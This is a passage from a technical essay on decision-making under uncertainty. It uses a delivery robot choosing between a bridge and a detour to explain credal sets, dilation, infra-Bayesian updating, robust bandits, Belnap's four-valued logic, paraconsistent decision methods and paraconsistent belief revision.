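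The range preserves the difference between having a lot of evidence and having only two reports that disagree, which an average would hide. Averaging the two reports gives 0.55. After thousands of test tosses of a slightly biased coin, the robot could also sensibly have a credence of 0.55 that the next toss will land heads, but it would know much more about the coin than it does about the bridge.

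In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Both choices make sense for someone who gives blue any probability from 0 to 2/3 and judges each bet by its worst case. In the worst case, red wins with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 0, while "blue or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and "red or yellow" with probability 1/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a rival explanation, that people suspect anyone who offers a bet of having rigged it. A single probability function can represent that suspicion.

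When evidence arrives, the agent conditionalizes each member of the set. Suppose the robot gets a report that is four times as likely if the bridge is open as if it is closed. The range from 0.2 to 0.9 becomes 0.5 to 0.97, and another independent report of the same strength makes it 0.8 to 0.99. But a robot that started with every p from 0 to 1 would learn nothing, because the range would still run from 0 to 1 after any such report. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from total ignorance, and pointed out that slightly narrower ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions.

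Updating removes the members of the set that gave the evidence probability zero. The robot can therefore still update when the technician reports a camera fault, as long as at least one member gave a fault a probability above zero. Otherwise the update is undefined, as before.

### Three decision rules

Over this credal set, the value of crossing, 20p − 10, runs from −6 to 8, and the detour is worth 4. Members with p above 0.7 recommend crossing and those with p below 0.7 recommend the detour. There are several rules for deciding when the members disagree:

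- **E-admissibility**, Levi's rule, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one member.
- **Maximality**, which Walley favored, permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected utility under every member.
- **The worst-case rule** selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

E-admissibility and maximality permit both crossing and the detour. The worst-case rule selects the detour, because 4 is better than −6.

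Suppose the robot can also pay 1 for a drone inspection, as in the previous section. For any p, inspecting is worth 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p.

| Option | Value | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 20p − 10 | −6 | 8 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Inspect for 1 | 3 + 6p | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Inspect for 4.5 | 6p − 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 |

Inspecting for 1 beats the detour if p is above 1/6 and beats crossing if p is below 13/14, or about 0.93. Inspecting is therefore the best option for every p in the set and under all three rules, so the robot can know it should inspect without settling on a value of p.

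At an inspection price of 4.5, E-admissibility and maximality give different answers. E-admissibility excludes inspecting because it is never the best option. The detour is better than inspecting when p is below 0.75, and crossing is better when p is above 0.68. Maximality permits inspecting because neither alternative beats it for every p in the set. Crossing is worse than inspecting at p = 0.2, and the detour is worse at p = 0.9. Permitting it looks like a mistake, because the robot could cross with probability 0.3 and otherwise take the detour. This mixture is worth 6p − 0.2, which is 0.3 more than inspecting for every p. If we count such mixtures as options, maximality excludes inspecting too.

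The worst-case rule is the most decisive of the three, but it chooses between crossing and the detour using only the lowest figure in the set. The robot would take the detour even if the map gave 0.99, and anyone who could add one low figure to the set could keep the robot off a bridge. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) respond to the charge of pessimism by saying that the rule often agrees with an ordinary Bayesian who spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Their response doesn't help here, because an even spread over the range gives p = 0.55, which also favors the detour regardless of the map's quality.

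### Preferences with gaps and cycles

A credal set can determine which options an agent prefers, rather than which it is permitted to choose. Truman Bewley proposed that an agent should consider one option at least as good as another only if its expected payoff is at least as high under every member of the set. By this standard the robot has no preference between crossing and the detour, but it isn't indifferent either. An indifferent robot would take the detour if its payoff rose from 4 to 5, whereas this robot would still have no preference, because 5 also lies between −6 and 8.

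Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the opposite rule, under which one option is at least as good as another if this holds under at least one probability in the set. The agent can now compare every pair of options, but its preferences may not be transitive. For example, a sure 4 is at least as good as crossing because this holds at p = 0.2, and crossing is at least as good as a sure 5 because this holds at p = 0.9. Transitivity would then make a sure 4 at least as good as a sure 5, which is false.

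Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a broader class of agents that have several credal sets. Suppose the robot consults two advisers. One trusts the camera and puts p between 0.2 and 0.5, while the other trusts the map and puts it between 0.75 and 0.9. The advantage of crossing over the detour is 20p − 14, which runs from −10 to −4 for the camera's adviser and from 1 to 4 for the map's. The robot could apply two tests:

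- Is at least one adviser sure that crossing is at least as good? The map's adviser is, with an advantage of at least 1.
- Does every adviser think that crossing may be at least as good? The camera's adviser doesn't, since the advantage is at most −4.

Nakamura and Yanagita proved that an agent in this class has complete preferences exactly when we can represent it as requiring only one of the tests to be passed. The agent satisfies a weak form of transitivity, which rules out the comparison of 4 with 5 above, exactly when we can represent it as requiring both. If one pass is enough, the robot finds crossing and the detour each at least as good as the other, so it is indifferent. If it requires both, it finds neither at least as good as the other.

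To have both properties, the agent must average the two scores. For crossing, the average of 1 and −4 is −1.5, so the robot takes the detour. This rule always gives an answer, but the answer depends on exactly where the ranges end. If the camera's adviser put the upper limit at 0.65 instead of 0.5, the average would be 0 and the robot would be indifferent.

Gaps in preference can lead an agent to miss a sure gain when it makes several choices in a row. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines an agent offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Each has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so the agent may refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded in 2010 that credences should be precise, because he thought no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing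 both bets. Others soon found one, and Elga acknowledged it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An agent can also avoid the problem by planning ahead and treating the two bets as one option, which is worth 5 under every probability in the set.

### Dilation

Planning ahead, however, can conflict with the choice the agent would make later. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin. Let U be an event that is independent of the toss and has an unknown probability u, such as a stranger's front door being blue. Let M be the statement "the coin lands heads if and only if U". M is true if the coin lands heads and the door is blue, or if the coin lands tails and the door isn't blue, so

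$$P(M)=\tfrac12u+\tfrac12(1-u)=\tfrac12$$

Every member of the credal set gives M probability 1/2, whatever value it gives u.

Then the agent sees the coin. If it landed heads, M is true exactly when U is, so M now has probability u. If it landed tails, M is true exactly when U is false, so M has probability 1 − u. The agent knows nothing about u, so in both cases the probability of M can be anything from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation.

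Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if M is true. Before the toss, the expected gain from buying it is 0.1 under every member of the set. After heads, the expected loss is 0.4 under the member with u = 0, and after tails it is 0.4 under the member with u = 1, so an agent that follows the worst-case rule refuses the ticket either way. If the ticket goes on sale only after the toss, the agent would pay up to 0.1 beforehand to avoid seeing the coin. If it buys the ticket before the toss and then sees the coin, it would sell the ticket for 0.01, losing 0.39 whichever way the coin fell.

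This can't happen to an agent with a single probability function. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers such an agent's expected utility.

Grünwald and Halpern give an example closer to everyday prediction, adapted here to the robot. Suppose the robot knows that a customer is at home two-thirds of the time, but has no idea how this relates to whether the porch light is on. If it ignores the light and guesses "home", it is wrong a third of the time. If it looks at the light and conditionalizes every member of its set, the probability that the customer is at home can be anything from 0 to 1, whether the light is on or off. The best worst-case policy is then to guess at random, which is wrong half the time. The better the robot's original knowledge, the more it loses by looking, as Grünwald and Halpern had noted in an earlier paper, *When Ignorance is Bliss*.

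### Whether dilation is reasonable

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation reveals a fault in credal sets. If you know that your credence in M will range from 0 to 1 tomorrow, whatever you learn, it seems your credence should already have that range today.

Defenders reply that the range is only a summary of the set. The member with u = 0.9 gives M probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. These average to 1/2, which is its credence before the toss, and the same holds for every other member. The range is the same after either result, but the probabilities that individual members give M differ. Defenders add that the toss is relevant to M, since an agent with a precise credence of 0.9 in U would raise its credence in M from 0.5 to 0.9 on seeing heads. The toss makes no difference to M's probability only if u is exactly 1/2, and the agent has no reason to assume that.

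This seems right as an account of belief. After heads, M is true exactly when the stranger's door is blue, and the agent knows nothing about the door. But it doesn't justify buying a ticket for 0.4 and selling it for 0.01. That loss comes from combining dilation with the worst-case rule. Under E-admissibility or maximality, the agent may still buy the ticket after heads, because buying has the higher expected value under members with u above 0.4. But it may also refuse, so these rules permit it to abandon a plan that was better under every member.

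### Making one plan and keeping to it

The agent could instead choose a complete plan before the toss and carry it out whatever happens. With the ticket on sale only after the toss, there are four plans:

| Plan | Expected gain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |
| Buy only after heads | ½(u − 0.4) | −0.2 |
| Buy only after tails | ½(0.6 − u) | −0.2 |
| Buy after either result | 0.1 | 0.1 |

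Buying after either result is best because the two purchases hedge each other. If u is low, buying after heads does badly and buying after tails does well, and if u is high, the reverse is true. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen no longer counts the purchase after tails as a hedge.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining a bookie who picks the least favorable member of the set. If the bookie must pick before the toss, no choice of u can make the plan to buy unprofitable, so the agent should keep to it. If the bookie can pick after seeing the coin, u = 0 makes the plan unprofitable after heads and u = 1 does so after tails, so the agent should refuse. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency and that the agent is only confusing two different games. An agent that refuses the ticket is protecting itself against the second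 kind of bookie, who couldn't exist in the coin example because U is independent of the toss.

An agent that keeps to its plan stays consistent over time. But once it has seen the coin, it must buy a ticket that looks bad by its own worst-case standard, so it gives up belief-action consistency. Keeping to the plan also works only for events the plan covers, so the robot still needs another way to update after an unforeseen call from the technician.

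### Rectangular sets

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found that a worst-case agent can conditionalize and still agree with its earlier plan if its set of probabilities is rectangular. We can build a probability function by taking the probabilities of the possible observations from one member of the set, and the conditional probabilities given each observation from any member, not necessarily the same one each time. The set is rectangular if it already contains every function we can build this way.

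Suppose a worst-case agent has a rectangular set of probability functions, each of which gives every observation a positive probability. Epstein and Schneider proved in 2003 that if this agent will prefer one plan to another whatever it observes, it prefers that plan beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern proved that, under the same conditions, a plan is best beforehand if and only if it is best after every observation. They also showed, with an example of two functions, that a set can avoid the conflict without being rectangular.

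The set in the coin example is not rectangular. The member with u = 0 gives M probability 0 after heads, and the member with u = 1 does so after tails. Combining the first member's probabilities after heads with the second's after tails produces a function under which M is certainly false. The stranger's door is then blue exactly when the coin lands tails, although the two are independent in the example. To make the set rectangular, the agent must add this function and all the other combinations. M can then have any probability from 0 to 1 both before and after the toss, so the agent refuses the ticket at both times, and would refuse it even at a price of 0.01. The agent is now consistent, but it has given up its knowledge that U is independent of the coin and that M has probability 1/2.

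In other cases the set is rectangular from the start. Suppose the robot's designers estimate three figures from separate records: how often the sign at the junction is green, how often the bridge is open when the sign is green, and how often the bridge is open when the sign is red. If each figure has its own range and nothing links them, every combination of values from those ranges is possible, so the set is rectangular.

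The condition is important for computer planners, which usually work backward. They evaluate the last choices first, then treat those values as the payoffs of earlier choices. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, points out that this method relies on the law of iterated expectation,

$$E[U]=E\big[E[U\mid W]\big]$$

where U is now the utility of an act and W is what the agent will observe. The law means that an act's value before an observation is the average of its values afterwards. In the coin example, a worst-case planner that works backward values buying at −0.4 after heads and −0.4 after tails, and so values the whole plan at −0.4. Its actual worst case is a gain of 0.1.

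A less pessimistic rule can fail the same test. Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an act by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Suppose an agent knows nothing about which of three states is real, and an act pays 1 in state 1 and 0 in the others. With equal weights, the act is worth 1/2. But suppose the agent will first learn whether state 3 is real. The act will then be worth 0 if state 3 is real and 1/2 if it isn't, and averaging these two values gives 1/4.

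### Updating that depends on the plan

The agent could also let its plan influence the update. After heads, it would keep only the members under which buying is still worthwhile, which are those with u of at least 0.4, and after tails only those with u of at most 0.6. It would then have no reason to abandon the plan. But if the ticket price were 0.3, it would keep every u of at least 0.3 after heads, so its beliefs about a stranger's door after the same coin toss would depend on the price of a ticket. This is uncomfortably close to letting the agent's goals determine its beliefs.

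In 1993 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a rule that keeps every member of the set. The agent evaluates each remaining choice together with what its plan would have earned if the observation had been different. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020 onward, includes those hypothetical earnings in the agent's beliefs. They intended it for agents that learn in a world too complex for any of the agents' hypotheses to describe fully. A hypothesis can therefore describe only part of the world, such as "every second signal is green", and assign no probabilities to the rest.

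Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the method in a simple form. In place of each probability function μ, the agent stores a function with a weight λ and an added number b, called the offset. If f is the payoff, the value is

$$\lambda E_\mu[f]+b$$

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent makes an observation, it deletes the possibilities the observation rules out, without scaling up the probabilities of the rest. It then adds to b the expected payoff its plan would have earned in the deleted possibilities. It still chooses the option with the best worst-case value. A final rescaling makes the numbers comparable to ordinary expectations but doesn't change the ranking of the options.

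In the coin example, suppose the agent has 0.4 in cash and can exchange it for the ticket. It plans to buy the ticket after either result, and the coin lands heads. For the member with probability u, the offset is the ticket's expected value in the tails branch, ½(1 − u).

| Choice after heads | From the heads branch | Offset | Total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | ½u | ½(1 − u) | ½ | 0.5 |
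| Refuse | 0.2 | ½(1 − u) | 0.7 − ½u | 0.2 |

So the agent buys the ticket, as planned. For the member with u = 0, the ticket's expected payoff after heads is zero, but the member's offset is high because the ticket would have done well after tails. The calculation still counts the ticket's value as insurance, and the agent doesn't need to add functions that contradict what it knows about the coin.

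The weights also record how well each member predicted the observation. If one member gave the observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, ordinary conditionalization would then weight them equally. With this method their weights are 0.5 and 0.01, so the agent's choice now makes much less difference to the value under the member that predicted badly. For an agent with one probability function, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the method reduces to conditionalization.

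The drawback is that the agent's state after an observation depends on its payoffs and its plan as well as on the evidence. If it had planned to refuse after tails, the offset would be 0.2 for every member and it would also refuse after heads. The method preserves the plan whether it is good or bad, and it requires the agent to have worked out what it would have done in situations that never arose.

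It can also recommend a sacrifice for the sake of something that didn't happen. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's introduction to the theory, includes a problem called counterfactual mugging. In a common version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks you for 100 dollars. After heads, it pays you 10,000 dollars if it predicted that you would have paid after tails. The plan to pay is worth 4,950 dollars before the toss, so an agent that still counts the heads branch after seeing tails will pay. Someone who thinks only future consequences should count will regard this as wasting 100 dollars.

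### Learning with credal sets

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which a choice doesn't affect the situation the agent faces next. The updating rule turns straight lines into straight lines, so their program can store just the corner points of a set instead of the whole set. In an environment with unknown probabilities, the agent had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best policy's reward) than classical learning agents. This result is encouraging because the method is designed to control worst-case regret, but such simple problems are a weak test of consistency over a long plan.

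There is also the question of how much computation learning takes. Kosoy introduced a suitable test problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Suppose the robot chooses a route every day. Each hypothesis gives each route a credal set of possible results, and an adversary may pick a different member of the true hypothesis's set each day. The robot doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret after T days is

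$$R_T=T\,V^*-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]$$

where r is the daily reward and V* is the best daily average it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. The robot therefore doesn't have to predict the adversary, only to do about as well as someone who knows the limits on what the adversary can do.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient learner for the version of this problem in which the rewards and the constraints on average results are all linear. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so over 100 times as many days, total regret is about ten times as large and average regret per day is about a tenth as large. They first describe a simpler learner that shows the basic idea. It picks any option for which it has no estimate yet, and otherwise the one with the best estimated worst case. It then tries that option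 many times in a row, averages the results, and widens its estimate of what is possible if the average falls outside it.

However, Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve them all unless P = NP. A robot that uses credal sets may therefore have to restrict the kinds of ignorance it can represent in order to learn in a reasonable time.

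## Four-valued and paraconsistent logic in decision-making

A credal set can represent two sources that disagree, but only if both supply probabilities. Many databases hold statements without probabilities, such as "the bridge is open", and some of these contradict each other. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a paraconsistent logic for a computer that has to answer questions from such a database. In this logic, a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

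### Belnap's four values

Belnap's computer keeps track of what its sources say about a statement, whether or not they are right. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) describes the four possible values:

- **T (told true):** some source says the statement is true, and none says it is false.
- **F (told false):** some source says it is false, and none says it is true.
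- **B (both):** the sources say it is true and also that it is false.
- **N (neither):** no source says anything about it.

In the bridge example, "the bridge is open" has the value B because the map and the camera conflict. If nobody has mentioned water on the detour, "the detour is under water" has the value N.

The logic treats truth and falsity separately, as *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) explains. An "and" statement is true when both parts are true, and false when at least one part is false. An "or" statement is true when at least one part is true, and false when both are false. "Not" swaps truth and falsity. These rules give the following tables:

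| A | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not A | F | T | B | N |

| and | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | F | B | N |
| **F** | F | F | F | F |
| **B** | B | F | B | F |
| **N** | N | F | F | N |

| or | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | T | T | T |
| **F** | T | F | B | N |
| **B** | T | B | B | T |
| **N** | T | N | T | N |

The odd entry is the conjunction of B and N, which is F. Suppose the sources disagree about whether the bridge is open (B) and say nothing about whether the ferry is running (N). "The bridge is open and the ferry is running" is false because one source says the bridge is closed, and it isn't also true because no source says the ferry is running.

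A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it has the value T (true) or B (both true and false) whenever all the premises do. Explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails every statement, therefore fails. For example, "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" can both have the value B while "the detour is under water" has the value N (neither true nor false), so the third statement does not follow from the first two.

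The disjunctive syllogism fails too. Suppose a dispatcher says that the bridge or the ferry is running, the camera shows that the bridge isn't, and the map shows that it is. "The bridge is running" then has the value B, so "the bridge or the ferry is running" can have the value B even if "the ferry is running" has the value F. It therefore doesn't follow from the dispatcher's report and the camera image that the ferry is running.

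This is a serious loss for an agent that works by ruling out options. Livingstone, the spacecraft diagnosis program, inferred that at least one of three components had failed. If two of them turn out to be working, the third must be faulty, but Belnap's logic doesn't allow that step.

### Getting the lost inference back

An agent using a paraconsistent logic can recover some classical inferences by marking statements as reliable. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) uses a logic with an extra symbol, ∘, for this purpose. If the agent accepts ∘A, classical logic applies to A, so the agent can infer B from "A or B" and "not A". But a contradiction about A then implies every sentence, so the agent must not mark A as reliable if its sources might still disagree about it.

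Another remedy is to reason only from statements with the value T. *Non-distributive relatives of ETL and NFL* (2024) discusses this approach, called "Exactly True Logic", in which a conclusion follows if it has the value T whenever all the premises do. If "the bridge or the ferry is running" and "the bridge isn't running" are both T, the ferry must be running. However, reasoning by cases is no longer valid, so a conclusion that follows from A and also from B may not follow from "A or B". The method also doesn't help the robot while the map and the camera disagree, since it can't use the camera's report.

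The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on paraconsistent logic describes a third approach, from the logicians Schotch and Jennings, which applies classical logic only to consistent subsets of the premises. The dispatcher's and the camera's reports are consistent with each other, so the robot can infer that the ferry is running. The method prevents explosion, which would require using the map's and the camera's reports together. It resembles de Kleer's truth maintenance system and shares its limitation. The conclusion about the ferry is only as reliable as the camera, and the method doesn't rank the sources.

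Belnap's four values are also designed for sources that report only "true" or "false". A computer that gets its reports from other computers may hear from one that a statement is T and from another that it is B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* explains that the receiving computer then needs 16 values, one for each subset of the original four, and a computer that receives reports from that one needs 65,536. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" still give the same logic at each level, so the computers don't need new rules of inference.

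### Preferences with reasons for and against

Tsoukiàs points out in *A first order, four-valued, weakly paraconsistent logic* that an agent without information should look for some, whereas an agent with contradictory information has a conflict to resolve. The theory of preference that Tsoukiàs developed with Philippe Vincke keeps these two cases separate.

The theory starts from the statement "x is at least as good as y" and gives it one of Belnap's values according to the reasons for and against it. It then does the same for "y is at least as good as x". With only T and F, there are three possible relations between two options: preference for one of them, indifference and incomparability. With four values there are ten. Some of them arise in the bridge example:

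| Reports | Crossing is at least as good | The detour is at least as good | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | T | F | Crossing is better |
| Map and camera | B | B | Hesitation because of conflict |
| None | N | N | Hesitation because of ignorance |

When the technician withdraws the camera's report, the robot moves from the second row to the first and crosses. Until then, it should check its sources against each other. In the third row it has no sources to check, so it should find one. This advice is useful if there is time to follow it, but if the robot has to choose at once, the ten relations don't determine what it should do. They also don't show how strong the reasons are. Fortemps and Słowiński use degrees of preference instead, because evidence is never complete.

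Kato (2026), in *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, applies Belnap's values to decisions that are grave and irreversible, and for which nobody has good probabilities. The model grades each possible move at one of three levels:

- A "definite" move has clear support.
- A "credible" move has support, possibly with evidence against it as well.
- A "possible" move is one that the evidence doesn't rule out.

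A cautious agent makes only definite moves, a moderate one also makes credible moves, and an optimistic one makes any possible move. Kato also defines four ways to turn the four values into a yes or no, each reflecting a different attitude to risk.

Kato used the proof assistant Lean to check that many of the theorems follow from the definitions, but this doesn't show that the definitions suit a particular decision. For example, a plan is feasible only if all its parts are, and Kato combines their values with Belnap's "and". A route that needs both a bridge with conflicting reports and a ferry with no reports gets the value F, as if the bridge were certainly closed. That may be right when a mistake would be catastrophic, but it would make an ordinary delivery robot reject many good routes.

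### The Paraconsistent Decision Method

Belnap's values do not distinguish a weak report from a strong one. Annotated logic, which the logician Newton da Costa and colleagues developed, attaches degrees to statements instead. In Jair Abe's version, each statement has a degree of favorable evidence, a, and a degree of unfavorable evidence, b. Both lie between 0 and 1, and they need not sum to 1. Belnap's T, F, B and N correspond to the extreme pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0).

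The Paraconsistent Decision Method uses these pairs to make decisions. Carvalho and Abe (2018), in *Decision Rules*, outline its main quantities, a degree of certainty and a degree of uncertainty, or contradiction:

$$\text{certainty}=a-b,\qquad \text{contradiction}=a+b-1$$

The user also sets a requirement level. If certainty is at or above that level, the result is yes. If it is at or below the negative of that level, the result is no. Anything in between is inconclusive. For a business decision, the user lists the factors that affect success, assigns evidence for and against to each, and combines these values into a single pair.

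For "the bridge is open", the map gives a = 0.9. The camera model puts the probability of an open bridge at 0.2, so we can set b = 0.8. With a requirement level of 0.6, the results are:

| Evidence | a | b | Certainty | Contradiction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and camera | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Inconclusive |
| Map only, counting its doubt as evidence against | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | Open |
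| Map only, with no evidence against | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Open |
| No reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Inconclusive |

There are two rows for the map alone because it isn't obvious what should replace the camera's 0.8. The map leaves a probability of 0.1 that the bridge is closed, and we could count that as unfavorable evidence or say that no source reports a closure. Both choices give the same answer here, but their answers can differ when more is at stake.

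When a and b sum to 1, we can read a as a probability p, and certainty is 2p − 1. The robot should cross if p exceeds 0.7, so the requirement level should be 0.4. If trying to cross a closed bridge is worth −100, p must exceed about 0.945, so the level should be about 0.89. A certainty of 0.8 then correctly keeps the robot off the bridge, but a certainty of 0.9 sends it across, although crossing has an expected value of −1. The requirement level must therefore come from the payoffs, and the user must be consistent about what counts as evidence against.

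The certainty formula is also less novel than it looks. If we treat a and 1 − b as two estimates of the probability that the bridge is open, their average is

$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=\frac{1+\text{certainty}}{2}$$

For the map and the camera this is 0.55, the same as the average of the two reports. Setting a requirement level for certainty is therefore the same as setting a threshold for the average, and it gives a careful source no more weight than a careless one. The method's main addition to averaging is the contradiction figure, which shows whether an average of 0.5 comes from two strong reports that conflict or from no reports at all.

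### Tests of the method and the Emmy robots

de Carvalho, Brunstein and Abe, in *Decision Making Method Based on Paraconsistent Annotated Logic and Statistical Method*, compare the method with statistical decision-making and describe their work as a first study. The developers' main example is whether to launch a new product, and they report that the two methods give compatible results. This is weak evidence for the method. The developers chose the example themselves, and agreement with statistics gives no reason to switch from statistics. A better test would apply both methods to many launches and compare their advice with how the products later sold.

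Abe and colleagues have also built small mobile robots called Emmy, which use the same logic to process imprecise or conflicting sensor data. In *Autonomous Mobile Robot Emmy III*, Torres, Abe and colleagues describe the third design and the earlier projects that led to it. Emmy II's main task is to avoid obstacles without a map. In *The New Hardware Structure of the Emmy II Robot*, Torres and Reis moved its control system to new hardware and tested it. Emmy III has the more difficult task of finding its way to a chosen point. Early work on it covered sensing and planning, and left the mechanical part for later. In *Application of Paraconsistent Annotated Evidential Logic Eτ for a Terrestrial Mobile Robot*, Bernardini, da Silva and Abe built another prototype that uses ultrasonic sensors to avoid collisions.

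These robots show that a small machine can run the calculations as it moves, but not that the logic improves its decisions, since robots with ordinary controllers avoid obstacles too. Testing for an advantage would require running the same robot with the same faulty sensors under both this logic and a standard probabilistic method.

### Probabilities that need not sum to 1

It is also possible to define probability over Belnap's logic directly. Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities for Decision Making in Situations of Uncertainty*, start with a set of states, each of which may support a statement, its negation, both or neither. They put an ordinary probability function on the states. The probability of A is then the total probability of the states that support A, including any that also support "not A". These probabilities obey three axioms:

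- Every probability lies between 0 and 1.
- If B follows from A in Belnap's logic, B is at least as probable as A.
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

If B is "not A", the last axiom becomes

$$P(A)+P(\neg A)=P(A\wedge\neg A)+P(A\vee\neg A)$$

In classical probability, a contradiction always has probability 0 and "A or not A" always has probability 1, so the probabilities of A and not A must sum to 1. In four-valued probability, a contradiction can have a positive probability, and "A or not A" can have a probability below 1. A robot may therefore assign 0.9 to "open" and 0.8 to "not open" without breaking any axiom.

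These two figures don't determine how much the evidence conflicts. Since "open or not open" has a probability of at most 1, the probability of conflict must be at least 0.7, which is the contradiction figure from the Paraconsistent Decision Method. It can't exceed 0.8, the probability of "not open". The two extremes are:

| What the states support | Least conflict | Most conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Only "open" | 0.2 | 0.1 |
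| Only "not open" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 |

The robot can't use 0.9 and 0.8 as betting rates without accepting a sure loss. The figures make more sense as measures of how much information supports each statement, but the robot then needs another step to reach a decision. It could ignore the states that support both statements or neither. If the conflict is as small as the figures allow, "open" would then have a probability of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and the robot would take the detour. If the conflict is as large as they allow, the probability would be 1 and the robot would cross. It could instead divide the weight of those states evenly between the two statements, which gives "open" a probability of 0.55 in both cases. The axioms give no reason to prefer either method.

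There is also more than one way to update on new information. Suppose the conflict is as small as possible and the robot learns that the bridge is open. If it keeps every state that supports "open", the probability of "not open" is still 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If it keeps only the states that support "open" alone, that probability falls to 0. Klein and colleagues report that natural extensions of the classical rule give five different versions of conditionalization.

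They also compare non-standard probabilities with Dempster-Shafer theory, an older method for measuring evidential support. It lets belief in A and belief in "not A" sum to less than 1, but never to more, so it can represent ignorance but not conflict. However, it represents vague reports better than non-standard probabilities do. If a dispatcher says that one of two bridges is closed without saying which, the robot can strongly believe "bridge 1 or bridge 2 is closed" while having no belief about either alone. Under the axioms above, the probability of an "or" statement can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of its two parts. Non-standard probabilities are therefore a poor fit for an agent that often learns that one of several things has gone wrong.

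*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) represents the support for and against a statement as a point in a square with Belnap's four values at the corners, much as annotated logic does with a and b. Borja Macías and colleagues add their reliability symbol to this kind of probability, which lets an agent measure how settled it considers its information. They describe reliability as an unwillingness to change one's opinion. For example, we may not know whether a mathematical conjecture is true, but still be certain that it is either true or false and not both.

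### Revising beliefs with a contradiction still in them

To avoid explosion, an AGM agent gives up the beliefs that conflict with new information before adding it. With a paraconsistent logic, the agent can add the information first, hold both conflicting statements while it investigates, and then give one up.

Borja Macías and colleagues describe a theory of this kind by Rafael Testa and colleagues. In it, an agent can give up any belief except those it has marked as reliable. If the agent adds the negation of a marked belief, every sentence follows from its beliefs. Marking a belief therefore carries a risk similar to giving its negation probability zero. If the robot has marked "the camera works" and then accepts the technician's report of a fault, its beliefs become useless.

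Eliano (2026), in *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation*, published in July, extends paraconsistent revision to abduction. In the classical version, a hypothesis explains a surprising fact if it meets four conditions:

- The hypothesis and the agent's beliefs together imply the fact.
- The hypothesis is consistent with those beliefs.
- The beliefs alone don't imply the fact.
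- The hypothesis alone doesn't imply it either.

Suppose the robot believes that the map is current, that the map shows the bridge as open, and that the camera works. These beliefs imply that the camera will show "open", but it shows "closed". Any hypothesis that, together with these beliefs, implies "closed" must contradict them, because they already imply the opposite. So no hypothesis can meet both of the first two conditions, and a classical agent can't explain the reading until it gives up at least one of these beliefs.

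Eliano replaces consistency with a weaker requirement, that the agent's beliefs not imply every sentence. The robot can then add the hypothesis that the bridge has closed, which explains the reading when combined with the belief that the camera works. The robot now believes both that the bridge is open and that it isn't, and can decide later whether to stop trusting the map.

This is useful to an investigator who wants to develop a hypothesis before deciding what it should replace. It is less useful to a robot that has to act, because the contradiction remains. The method also only selects among available hypotheses and doesn't produce new ones. It selects them using a ranking that somebody must still supply, as in the original AGM theory. Eliano's system includes a reliability symbol but leaves its role to a second paper.

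### Reports as evidence or as beliefs

The most important objection to all these methods is that an agent shouldn't believe contradictory reports. "The map marks the bridge as open" and "the camera shows it as closed" are consistent, and the robot can conditionalize on both. Slater (2007), in *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, argues similarly that a database should record where each claim came from, because it then contains no contradiction and doesn't need a paraconsistent logic.

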